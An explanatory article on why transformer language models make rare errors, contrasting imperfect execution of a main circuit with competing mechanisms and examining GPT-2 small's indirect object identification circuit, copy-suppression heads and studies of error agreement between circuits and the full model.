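# Rare errors in transformers: imperfect execution of one circuit or competition between mechanisms

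## What the explanations claim about a rare error

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in almost all current language models. Given some text, it scores every possible next word or word fragment, and repeating that step produces sentences, sums and program code. On many narrow tasks, a trained transformer answers correctly nearly every time but still gives wrong answers, called *residual errors*, on a small share of inputs that look no harder than the rest.

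Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, has mostly studied how models succeed, which leaves open why they still make rare errors. Either the circuit that normally produces the right answer ran imperfectly, or another part of the network outweighed it.

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, rarely fails at indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model favours the right name on 99.3% of such prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives an exception: "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The next word should be "Sara", since Courtney is the one giving, but the model scores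 "Courtney" higher. Only the gift makes this prompt unusual. The network may have detected only weakly that Courtney appears twice. It may have detected the repetition well enough, but something else in the sentence raised Courtney's score. Or the word "bone" may have disturbed the way later layers looked up the two names.

### From tokens to a margin

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer then adds its output to a running vector at each token position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call this running vector the *residual stream* in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (the name is unrelated to residual errors). GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a block of neurons.

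Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at this position and every earlier one. It compares the query with each key to determine how much weight each position gets, with the weights summing to 1. It then adds up the weighted values, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds the product to the current position's stream. On the hospital prompt, a head whose query at the last position matches the key at "Sara" can copy that name to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The standard formula for the weights never gives exactly zero, so irrelevant tokens always receive a little attention.

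The neurons are in a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The better the residual stream matches a neuron's input pattern, the more of its fixed output vector the neuron adds to the stream.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to produce a *logit* for every token in the vocabulary, a raw score not yet converted to a probability. Because multiplication distributes over addition, the logit of "Sara" splits into a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP and one for the original token vector. The network rescales the vector just before this multiplication, by an amount that depends on the vector itself, so the split is exact only for the scale used on a particular run. If a researcher deletes a component, the scale changes, and so does the output of every later component that read from the deleted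 one.

The quantity to watch is the *margin*, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of its strongest rival:

margin = logit(right answer) − highest logit among the wrong candidates

With two names, the margin is the logit of the right answer, "Sara", minus the logit of "Courtney", so a negative margin means an error. Each logit is a sum over components, so the margin is also a sum, in which each component contributes an amount for or against the right answer. Wang and colleagues measured an average margin of 3.56 over 100,000 IOI prompts.

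### Circuits and the experiments behind them

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for IOI. The *main circuit* of a task is the circuit that produces the right answer on most inputs.

Evidence for a circuit comes from interfering with the network. *Ablation* replaces a component's output with something uninformative and measures how much worse the model performs. The replacement can be zero, an average over many prompts, or the value from another prompt; a newer variant learns the constant that disturbs the model least. The choice matters because later components may depend on the component's usual average output. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results and used averages over prompts with three unrelated names instead. Such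 an average preserves the information that the position holds a name, but not which name repeats.

*Patching* copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) ran Meta's Llama 3 8B on "226 - 68 =" while inserting the output that one component had produced on "21 + 17 =". If the probability moves from 158 towards 38, the component matters to the calculation. Path patching changes only what a component sends along one route, for instance into the queries of a later head.

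A researcher with a candidate circuit then ablates everything outside it and checks how much of the model's performance survives. That share is the circuit's *faithfulness*. Nikankin and colleagues define it as

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

where NL is the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit, c is the circuit, M the whole model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. A circuit that does no better than the fully ablated model gets 0 and one that matches the whole model gets 1. Their arithmetic circuit reached 0.96.

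High faithfulness is weak evidence that a circuit explains a model's errors. Nikankin and colleagues searched for their circuit using only prompts that the model completed correctly, a common practice that keeps irrelevant components out. Including the errors would barely change the average faithfulness score. If a model fails on 7 of 1,000 prompts, a circuit that answers all 1,000 correctly agrees with the model on 993 of them but explains none of its errors.

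### What noise means when the weights are fixed

A trained transformer's weights are fixed, so the same prompt gives the same logits every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. GPT-2 small, for example, will favour "Courtney" on the hospital prompt however often one runs it. People often attribute rare errors to noise, but that word needs to be used carefully here.

Randomness does enter when a system picks a token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and many applications then draw the next token at random from them. If only two candidates matter, the right one has probability 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)). At a margin of 3.56, a random draw between the two names would still produce the wrong one about 2.8% of the time. Always taking the highest-scoring token removes these errors, because the right answer has the higher score, but it does not remove a residual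 error. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) make the same distinction in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. Their theory concerns the output vector from which the token is drawn, which is deterministic even when the choice of token is random.

"Noise" can then only mean a deviation that varies from input to input without following the structure of the task. In IOI the answer depends on which name repeats, not on whether the scene is a hospital or a shop, or whether the gift is a bone or a snack. An ideal mechanism would give the same margin in all these cases, but a real one's margins vary. Raju and Netrapalli express this as an error vector, the difference between the model's final vector and the one an idealised model would produce. The error vector is fixed for any given input, but across inputs they treat its components as if drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Rounding errors in a table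 of logarithms are similar, because each entry has one definite error and yet the errors look random from entry to entry.

Calling a model's deviations noise partly means that nobody has explained them yet. It also implies that no compact rule would predict them on new inputs, a claim that later work could overturn. For example, if someone showed that words for animals and their belongings reliably make the model favour the giver's name, a describable mechanism would account for some of the deviations.

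### Four explanations

Under **imperfect execution**, the main circuit follows the right algorithm, but some value within it deviates from what the algorithm requires, and on a few inputs the deviation is large enough to change the answer. Raju and Netrapalli offer the most explicit version, for long repetitive tasks such as adding many-digit numbers. In their account, the model gives some attention to irrelevant tokens, the resulting small errors accumulate over the length of the input, and the model outputs a wrong token once the error vector exceeds a threshold. They predict that accuracy stays near 100% on short inputs and then falls, and that only a handful of wrong tokens are likely alternatives to the right one. Their theory also suggests a remedy that doesn't require access to the network's internals. Accuracy on multiplication rose when they had a model rewrite the numbers as polynomials,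 which tags each digit with its own power of x.

A **competing mechanism** is a computation outside the main circuit that supports a different answer and sometimes outweighs it. The main circuit may be working as usual when this happens. Rai, Moran and colleagues argue for this explanation in *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies seven language models that had to produce the right number of closing parentheses. They found attention heads and neurons that promote answers independently. Some reliably promote the right answer, others often promote wrong ones, and an error occurs when the unreliable components dominate the sum. Opposition to the right answer is weak evidence of a competing mechanism on its own, because GPT-2 small has heads that routinely lower the right name's logit even on prompts the model gets right. A competing mechanism has to oppose the right answer more strongly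 than usual on the prompts that fail.

With **corrupted input**, components outside the main circuit feed it misleading information, which it processes as usual, so the wrong answer comes from the same heads that would output a right one. Zhang and colleagues traced such cases in GPT-2 small, where heads outside the published circuit change the queries of the heads that copy a name, or the keys those heads use to find it. When they patched the altered signal into the published circuit, the circuit produced the model's wrong name on most of the errors studied. Replacing what the outside heads had read from the object word with what they would have read from "snack" often restored the right name.

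The remaining possibility is that there is **no main circuit**, meaning no single algorithm that could run well or badly. According to Nikankin and colleagues, Llama 3 8B does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", simple rules that each respond to a pattern in the input and support a set of answers. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Many small boosts like this combine to make 158 the model's answer to "226 - 68 =". The neurons still form a circuit, since ablating the rest of the model leaves performance largely intact, but no single step computes the answer. An error occurs when the combined boosts favor a wrong answer. When Nikankin and colleagues compared right and wrong completions, they found that the rules gave the right answer slightly less total support in the wrong ones, even though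 plenty of rules still applied.

These accounts lead to different expectations about a collection of errors:

| Explanation | Where errors cluster | Does the same wrong answer recur? | What repairs an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect execution | On inputs that strain the main circuit, such as long ones with many similar tokens | Not dependably; wrong answers scatter over a few plausible rivals | Restoring the value that strayed inside the main circuit |
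| Competing mechanism | On inputs with the feature that activates the competitor | Yes: the answer that the competitor supports | Returning the competitor to its usual level, with the main circuit untouched |
| Corrupted input | On inputs with the feature to which the outside components respond | Yes, wherever the same misleading signal arrives | Restoring the signal that enters the main circuit, or the component that sent it |
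| No main circuit | Wherever the rules' combined support for the right answer falls short | Sometimes; the likeliest rivals satisfy many of the same rules | Many small changes in support, with no single component responsible |

Repeating the same wrong answer is informative only if the model could have given other wrong answers. Researchers usually score IOI by comparing two names, so every error is a choice of the repeated name, whatever caused it, and the evidence has to come from which prompts fail. Arithmetic problems have hundreds of possible wrong answers, so the pattern of mistakes can be more informative.

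The explanations also overlap. Rai and colleagues describe sound and faulty mechanisms, but they also report that predictions emerge from many components, most of which promote right and wrong tokens together. This resembles a bag of heuristics. A heuristic that supports the wrong answer on some prompt could equally be called a small competing mechanism if a main circuit supports the right answer.

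### An invented example: two routes to a margin of −0.2

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that on an ordinary prompt the main circuit contributes 3.0 to the margin and a path outside it contributes −0.6. The margin is then 2.4, well above zero, and the model answers correctly. On another prompt the margin is −0.2 and the model errs.

Under imperfect execution, the circuit's contribution has fallen from 3.0 to 0.4, while the outside path still adds −0.6. Under a competing mechanism, the circuit still contributes 3.0, but the outside path now adds −3.2. Both sums equal −0.2, so in both cases the right answer gets about 45% of the probability that the two candidates share, and the model outputs the same wrong token. The output alone therefore can't show whether the circuit nearly failed or worked normally and was narrowly outweighed.

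Interventions can, though only some of them:

| Intervention | Margin under imperfect execution | Margin under a competing mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Set the circuit's contribution to its ordinary 3.0 | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| Set the outside path to its ordinary −0.6 | −0.2 | 2.4 |
| Remove the outside path (set it to 0) | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Double the circuit's contribution | 0.2 | 2.8 |

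Returning one part at a time to its ordinary value distinguishes the explanations. Removing the outside path repairs both errors, because even its ordinary −0.6 was enough to cause an error when the circuit was weak. Doubling the circuit's contribution also repairs both, so neither of these interventions can separate the explanations. The same problem affects the parentheses work, where Rai and colleagues repair errors by scaling up the reliable components by factors of up to 2. Success shows that useful components were present, but they may merely have run weakly. An error at −0.2 needs a push of only slightly more than 0.2 to become a right answer, and almost any disturbance might supply that by accident, so the size of the recovery is better evidence than the flip from wrong to right.

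Corrupted input would produce the same first column of contributions as imperfect execution, with 0.4 from the circuit and −0.6 from the outside path. Setting the circuit's output back to 3.0 would also repair the error. The two causes could be distinguished only by restoring an outside component upstream of the circuit to its ordinary value and letting the network recompute everything after it. If that returned the circuit's output to 3.0, the cause would be corrupted input.

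Even then, the classification of the error depends on which components researchers count as part of the main circuit. If they include the upstream component, the same misleading signal becomes a deviation inside the circuit, and the error becomes a case of imperfect execution. A claim that the main circuit failed, or that another mechanism overrode it, is definite only if it specifies which components belong to the circuit and what each should compute.

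## When GPT-2 small picks the wrong name

In 2022, Wang and colleagues specified which attention heads make up GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification and what each group of heads does. They described their work as the largest attempt up to then to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. Later work has found gaps in the circuit, but the circuit remains the starting point for studying GPT-2 small's errors on this task.

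### The circuit, step by step

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-2 small finds the missing name by collecting the names so far (Mary, John, John), removing any that occurs more than once, and outputting the one left.

The network first has to detect that "John" occurs twice, which it does in two ways. Duplicate Token Heads at the second "John" attend back to the first one and write its position into the residual stream. Less directly, Previous Token Heads at "went", the word after the first "John", record that the preceding word was "John", and Induction Heads at the second "John" then attend to "went" because of that record. Later layers use the Induction Heads' output as a signal that "John" has appeared before and where. This differs from the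 usual role of induction heads, which is to help a model continue a repeated sequence and here would mean predicting another "went".

S-Inhibition Heads (the S stands for subject) work at the final word, "to". On average they place 0.51 of their attention on the second "John", and they write the information stored there into the queries of the Name Mover Heads. The Name Movers then attend less to both occurrences of "John" and more to "Mary", which gets 0.59 of their attention on average, and they copy the name they attend to.

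Negative Name Mover Heads attend to names much as the Name Movers do, but they lower those names' logits. Backup Name Mover Heads contribute little until someone removes the Name Movers. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers, the average margin fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over the copying and the negative heads lowered the correct name's logit less than before.

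| Group | Heads (layer.head, counted from 0) | Attends from → to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" → first "John" | Records at "went" which word came before it |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" → first "John" | Signals the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" → "went" | Signals the same by another route |
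| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" → second "John" | Turns the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" → "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" → "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" → mostly names, in varying proportions | Mostly copies names if the Name Movers are missing |

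One experiment on the S-Inhibition Heads shows how this machinery could produce a wrong name. The heads pass on two pieces of information: a token signal (avoid the name "John") and a position signal (avoid the place where the first "John" stands). Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered prompts, so that either signal could be correct or point to the wrong name. The average margin then roughly followed

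margin ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × token signal

where a correct signal counts as 1, an inverted one as −1, and a token signal about some unrelated name as 0. With both signals inverted, the measured margin fell from 3.55 to −3.16, which means the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". Inverting the position signal alone gave −0.99. The Name Movers therefore don't need to malfunction for the model to give the wrong name, since they will copy "John" if the S-Inhibition Heads point them to it.

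Wang and colleagues included only attention heads in the circuit and left every MLP running. The MLPs matter, because knocking out all those after the first layer lowered the average margin to −1.1, but the circuit doesn't describe what they contribute.

### When both names repeat

If GPT-2 small excludes repeated names, it should make more errors when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction by inserting an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the one in which John and Mary go to the store and the one in which John hands over a bottle of milk. Mary is still the right answer, but her name now also occurs twice. In control prompts, the extra sentence was about John instead.

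| Prompts | Average margin | Subject outscores indirect object | Average probability of the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 0.7% | 49% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 0.4% | 59% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 23.4% | 36% |

GPT-2 small did slightly better on the control prompts than on ordinary prompts, so the extra sentence itself is unlikely to cause the errors. How much performance drops depends on whose name the sentence repeats, as expected from the circuit.

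The algorithm would do worse than the model, though. Taken literally, it would eliminate both names and have nothing left to output, yet GPT-2 small preferred the right name on more than three-quarters of these prompts. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they did not fully understand what was happening. They saw the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which never happened in the prompts they had used to derive the circuit. They also conceded that, with enough effort, someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit. One plausible reading is that the S-Inhibition Heads pass on a signal against each name, and the one against John is usually stronger.

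*GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm…*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a smaller experiment that fits that reading. It repeats "Mary" inside a place name, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". Across 128 pairs of prompts, the share of right answers fell only from 95.4% with a neutral place name, such as "Cedar Park", to 94.5% with the repeated name, and the average margin fell by only 0.23. The Duplicate Token Heads responded to the "Mary" in "Mary Park" about as strongly as they do to a repeated subject, but the S-Inhibition Heads mostly kept attending to the second "John".

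So detecting a repeated name is not enough to suppress it. The difference between the two experiments suggests that suppression also depends on whether the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the place where the name is repeated. The evidence for this is limited to attention patterns, since the post includes no patching experiments.

The averages in Wang and colleagues' experiment also give a rough idea of which prompts fail. If margins on ordinary prompts follow a bell curve, an average of 3.55 with 0.7% of prompts below zero implies a standard deviation of about 1.45. Moving that curve down to an average of 1.23 without widening it would put about 20% of prompts below zero, close to the 23.4% observed. On this estimate, repeating "Mary" lowers the margin by a similar amount on most prompts, and the model fails on those where the margin was already small.

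These errors occur in sentences where both names repeat, which the algorithm doesn't cover, so we can explain them without a deviation within the circuit or a competitor outside it. The 0.7% are harder to explain, because the algorithm gives the right name for every one of those prompts.

### Names that should be interchangeable

Some ordinary prompts start with much smaller margins than others, partly because of the names in them. *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI*, a 2024 LessWrong post, reports results for GPT-2 small on all of the roughly 9 million prompts that the original templates and word lists can produce with the subject's name first. The model scored the subject above the indirect object on 1.348% of them, or about 125,000 prompts. Wang and colleagues found a rate of 0.7%, and Zhang and colleagues found 0.884% (884 errors in 100,000 prompts). Both of their samples mixed the two name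 orders, so the three rates describe different sets of prompts.

Many of the errors involved a subject called Lisa. When Lisa was the subject and Katie the indirect object, the average margin was 0.018, with a standard deviation of 1.19. If the margins were spread evenly around that average, the model picked the wrong name on roughly half of these prompts. Average margins were also low, between 0.20 and 0.28, when Lisa was the subject and the indirect object was Alicia, Michelle, Samantha or Lindsay.

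The proposed algorithm treats all names alike, so a perfect implementation would give Lisa and Katie the same margin as any other pair. At least two explanations are possible. GPT-2 small may execute the algorithm imperfectly because it represents Lisa and Katie so similarly that a signal reducing the Name Movers' attention to one also reduces their attention to the other. Or a competing mechanism outside the circuit may make "Lisa" a likely next word regardless of who is giving what to whom.

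A general preference for "Lisa" should lower the margin by about the same amount whoever the partner is. There is some evidence for this, since the average margin for Lisa with partners other than Katie was only about 1.8, well below the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured across all names. But the average with Katie was another 1.8 lower, which a general preference can't explain. The extra drop has to come from something specific to the pair, such as similar representations. The post reports only final scores, so the mechanism remains a guess.

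The larger models made far fewer errors on the same prompts, with error rates of 0.044% for GPT-2 Medium and 0.064% for GPT-2 Large. Their errors showed no comparable clusters when sorted by name and by the other template slots.

### What the 26 heads leave out

Zhang and colleagues compared the circuit with the full model error by error and found that the circuit gives the right name on most of the prompts the full model gets wrong. Studying the circuit alone therefore cannot settle whether the errors come from imperfect execution or from competition between mechanisms. Wang and colleagues had already found signs that their list of the circuit's heads was incomplete.

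Their test for this starts from the possibility that a network contains two separate circuits for the same task, either of which would be enough. A researcher who finds only one of them will still measure high faithfulness. The omission becomes visible when the researcher removes some of the known heads from both the circuit and the full model. The circuit then collapses, while the model carries on with the help of the components that the researcher missed. Wang and colleagues therefore define an incompleteness score for any set K of heads in the circuit:

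incompleteness(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Here F is the average margin, C is the circuit, and M is the full model. A complete circuit would score close to zero for every K.

The 26 heads have too many subsets to test them all. Removing randomly chosen sets, or a whole group such as all the Name Movers, left only a small gap between circuit and model. Wang and colleagues then built sets greedily, adding at each step the head from a random sample that changed the gap most. Some of these sets left a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original average margin. The heads in these sets formed no obvious pattern. One set combined a Negative Name Mover, an Induction Head and both Previous Token Heads.

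The gap shows that heads outside the circuit can change the margin by almost its full usual size when particular heads inside the circuit are missing. A change that large would be more than enough to turn a small positive margin into an error. But the search looked for the worst cases, so the gap does not measure how much the circuit misses on an ordinary prompt. Finding out whether heads outside the circuit cause errors in an intact model requires looking at the prompts that fail.

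Variengien, a co-author of the circuit paper, later applied a stricter test that gave a similar impression. The test, causal scrubbing, replaces a model's internal values with values from other inputs wherever a hypothesis implies that this should make no difference. Scrubbing preserved only 22% of the average margin, and the margin varied enormously from prompt to prompt. He concluded that the circuit is probably among the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small succeeds, but that many more paths matter and nobody knows how to describe them briefly.

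A commenter on *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object identification*, a forum post that accompanied the original paper, defended leaving such things out. The commenter argued that someone who wants to explain good performance has little reason to care about "noise", and that a full account of it would have to cover even the behaviour of a network with random weights, but added that explaining success is not enough if the aim is to understand failures.

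### Heads that lower the right name's score

Some opposition to the right answer comes from within the published circuit. With the rest of the model ablated, the circuit has an average margin of about 3.1. Removing both Negative Name Movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, raises it to 4.07, so together they lower the margin by about one logit. Removing only one of them has much less effect (3.13 without head 11.10, 3.27 without head 10.7), because the remaining head then lowers the margin by more.

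Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge its predictions, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it has a general function that isn't specific to indirect objects. Language models often predict that an earlier word will appear again. After "All's fair in love and", early parts of GPT-2 small predict another "love". Head 10.7 detects that prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

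McDougall and colleagues supported this account partly by examining the head's weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. A similar calculation for attention showed that for 95.7% of the vocabulary, when the model predicts a token, the head's best match among all possible earlier tokens is that same token.

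McDougall and colleagues then stripped the head of everything except copy suppression. The reduced head could lower only the logits of tokens it attended to, and only if those tokens were among the model's most likely predictions at that point. It preserved 76.9% of the original head's effect on the model's output. The remaining 23.1% is unexplained, and the researchers say they cannot predict exactly when or how strongly the head suppresses a word in different contexts.

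In the naming task, the Name Movers raise "Mary" and the negative heads lower it in response, though McDougall and colleagues note that this is not enough to change the model's top prediction. This dependence explains part of the odd result from the knockout of the Name Movers. When the Name Movers no longer raise "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, so they lower it less. This reduction accounted for 39% of the total compensation by later components for the missing heads.

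Whether a negative head belongs to the main circuit or competes with it depends on the criterion. Faithfulness alone would favour treating it as a competitor and leaving it out of the circuit. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads, and its average margin came within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46.

The negative heads suppress the name that the Name Movers promote. If the Name Movers wrongly promoted "John", copy suppression would make "John" less likely and so help the right answer. A rival to the main circuit would instead support a particular wrong answer regardless of the Name Movers. The negative heads therefore resemble a brake on the circuit's output more than a separate mechanism, and it is reasonable to count them as part of the main circuit, as Wang and colleagues did.

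Negative heads that always cancel the same fraction of the Name Movers' contribution can still cause an error when that contribution is weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fraction is a quarter. If the Name Movers contribute 4.0, the negative heads reduce that to 3.0 and the model still picks the right name. But if the Name Movers contribute only 0.7 and other components −0.6, the negative heads take away 0.175 and the margin falls from 0.1 to −0.075. Removing the negative heads would repair this error, even though they cancelled the usual quarter and the unusual value was the Name Movers' weak contribution.

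The head would count as a competitor on a prompt where it suppressed "Mary" much more than expected from the Name Movers' output. This can happen in principle, because McDougall and colleagues could not predict the strength of suppression. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that it does happen, tracing errors in which altered keys made a Negative Name Mover retrieve the right name more strongly and a Name Mover retrieve it less strongly.

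### Failures on "the keys"

The most lopsided failures reported on this task depend on the object being given. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 prompts with eight objects, including a drink, a book and the flowers. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts (93.3%) where the object was "the keys", compared with 19 of the 255 prompts (7.5%) that used the other seven objects.

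They looked for an explanation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's residual stream as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Many such features respond to a recognisable topic. Of the 24,576 features for the input to layer 8, feature 17,491 differed most between failures and successes. This feature, automatically labelled "cryptographic keys", was on average about 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones.

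This suggested that the word "keys" might activate a concept from computer security that interferes with the choice of a name, but the explanation did not hold up when Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi checked it in three ways. If it had, it would have been a clear example of a competing mechanism, with a known trigger and a readable label.

They began by removing the feature's contribution from the residual stream at every position of the 45 prompts. Accuracy should have risen if the feature caused the failures, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, a loss of one more prompt. They also compared how well different signals predicted failure, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The top 100 features scored 0.927, and the plain residual-stream vector scored 0.929 without any autoencoder, so the features had made the signal easier to label without adding information. Finally, they repeated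 the procedure on five randomly generated sets of prompts. The failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one set.

The simplest explanation is that the feature responds to the word "keys" and that prompts with this word tend to fail for some other reason. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi leave open that several features act together or that the harm occurs in an earlier layer. The circuit gives some reason to take an earlier layer seriously, because all the heads that detect repeated names and two of the four S-Inhibition Heads run before layer 8. Deleting a feature at the input to layer 8 could not undo any damage to their output.

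A more basic problem is how the study counted failures. Wang and colleagues compared the logits of two names. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi let GPT-2 small continue the sentence freely, always taking the most likely next token, and counted a success only if the first word was the indirect object's name. A continuation such as "the" or "his" would therefore count as a failure, even if the model still scored Mary far above John. Such continuations are plausible, because the right name gets an average probability of only 49% even on Wang and colleagues' prompts. The study's 20.3% overall failure rate therefore doesn't measure how often the model picks the wrong person.

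The distinction matters especially for "keys", because English often continues "the keys to" with "the", as in "the keys to the car". If GPT-2 small wrote "the" on most of the 45 prompts, the name circuit may have worked correctly while "the" outscored both names. That would still be competition between mechanisms, but the name circuit would be competing with ordinary phrase completion, and the model would not have picked a wrong name. The paper gives the number of failures for each object but doesn't break down which words the model produced instead. Comparing the logits of the two names on these prompts would show whether "keys" affects the choice between them.

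## Why the published circuit misses most of those errors

Zhang and colleagues found that with every attention head outside the published 26-head circuit ablated, GPT-2 small gave the right name on about 85% of the 884 ordinary IOI prompts that the full model got wrong. If those errors arose because the circuit executes its algorithm imperfectly, it should have given the same wrong names on its own.

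### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

Because rare errors hardly affect an average over all prompts, Zhang and colleagues split the prompts by whether the full model answers correctly. Within each group, they measured how often the circuit makes the same choice as the model:

A_ok = P(C(x) = M(x) | M(x) = y(x))

A_err = P(C(x) = M(x) | M(x) ≠ y(x))

Here y(x) is the right answer to prompt x, M(x) is the candidate answer with the highest logit in the full model, and C(x) is the circuit's choice among the same candidates. A_ok is the agreement on correct prompts, and A_err is the *error agreement*. On the hospital prompt the model chooses "Courtney", so a circuit that outputs "Sara" is correct but doesn't reproduce the model's answer. If a task has more than two candidates, a circuit that gives a different wrong answer also doesn't reproduce the model's answer.

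The comparison included three circuits that algorithms had found. ACDC removes connections one at a time and leaves each one out if the model's output barely changes. EAP-IG estimates the effect of every connection from gradients and keeps those with the largest effects. Edge Pruning learns which connections it can switch off. All three searches used the model's full output distribution as the target, not the right answers, so a circuit that matched it perfectly would have reproduced the model's errors.

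These are the results on IOI under mean ablation, with averages taken over three-name prompts:

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Agreement on correct prompts | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

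Faithfulness here compares average margins, so a value above 1, as for ACDC and Edge Pruning, means that the circuit's average margin for the right name is larger than the model's. Such a circuit lacks something that normally works against the right name, so it unsurprisingly avoids many of the model's errors. The published circuit is more puzzling, because its average margin is slightly below the model's, yet it avoids most of the model's errors.

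The published circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts, so a single agreement score would hide the errors it misses. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports a similar score of 99.00% for the IOI circuit. That test also counted the model's mistakes as targets, but it used only 100 prompts, which would include about one mistake at the usual error rate.

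The choice of ablation also affects the result. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each omitted signal with its value on one other prompt, the share of the model's errors that the published circuit matched rose to 40.6%, but the share of correct answers it matched fell to 91.2% and its faithfulness fell to 0.644. A weakened circuit gives the wrong name more often on every kind of prompt, and some of its mistakes will coincide with the model's. With learned constants as replacements, the circuit matched nearly all of the model's correct answers but only 10.0% of its errors.

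### Whether the errors are merely close calls

A simpler explanation would be that the wrong name wins only by a small margin when the model errs. Ablating more than a hundred heads disturbs the model heavily and could easily reverse such a narrow preference, while most right answers win by several logits and would stay the same. Low error agreement would then result from the size of the margins and would be weak evidence about what the circuit lacks.

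Zhang and colleagues tested this by trying to match each error with a correct prompt on which the winning name led by the same margin, to within 0.1 logits. They found matches for 805 of the 884 errors. If ablation only changed the logits at random, it should overturn narrow correct answers about as often as narrow errors.

| Circuit (mean ablation) | Agreement on matched correct prompts | Agreement on matched errors |
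|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| ACDC | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| EAP-IG | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 93.0% | 11.1% |

The gap narrowed in every row but remained large. It also stayed positive for all four circuits under the other two kinds of ablation. So on IOI, the closeness of the errors does not alone explain why they disappear.

Matching cannot rule out a constant shift towards the right name. If ablation raised every margin by one logit, narrow errors would become right answers and narrow successes would stay right. The published circuit's average margin rules out such a shift across all prompts, but not on the close ones. Because there are only two names, the circuit chose the subject whenever it disagreed with a right answer or agreed with a wrong one. This happened on 5.1% of the narrow successes and 14.8% of the narrow errors. The circuit is more likely to be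 wrong where the model is wrong, but it usually chooses the right name on both kinds of prompt.

The influence that pulled these margins close to zero may lie mostly outside the 26 heads. Replacing its source with an average would remove it, which would explain why narrow errors and narrow successes both return to a comfortable margin. The influence could still be either an organised mechanism or many small, unrelated effects, because averaging would remove both.

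When the ablation used values from other prompts, the published circuit chose the subject on 40.0% of the matched errors, but also on 28.7% of the matched successes. Much of the apparent improvement to 40.6% therefore came from a general tendency to choose the subject on close calls.

### Python arguments, science questions and subtraction

The gap is less regular on other tasks. In one, a small transformer with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs reads the first line of a Python function, which lists the arguments, and then a docstring (the text that documents the function) that describes some of them in order. The model has to name the next argument. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, found a circuit for this task and reported that it recovered at most half of the model's performance.

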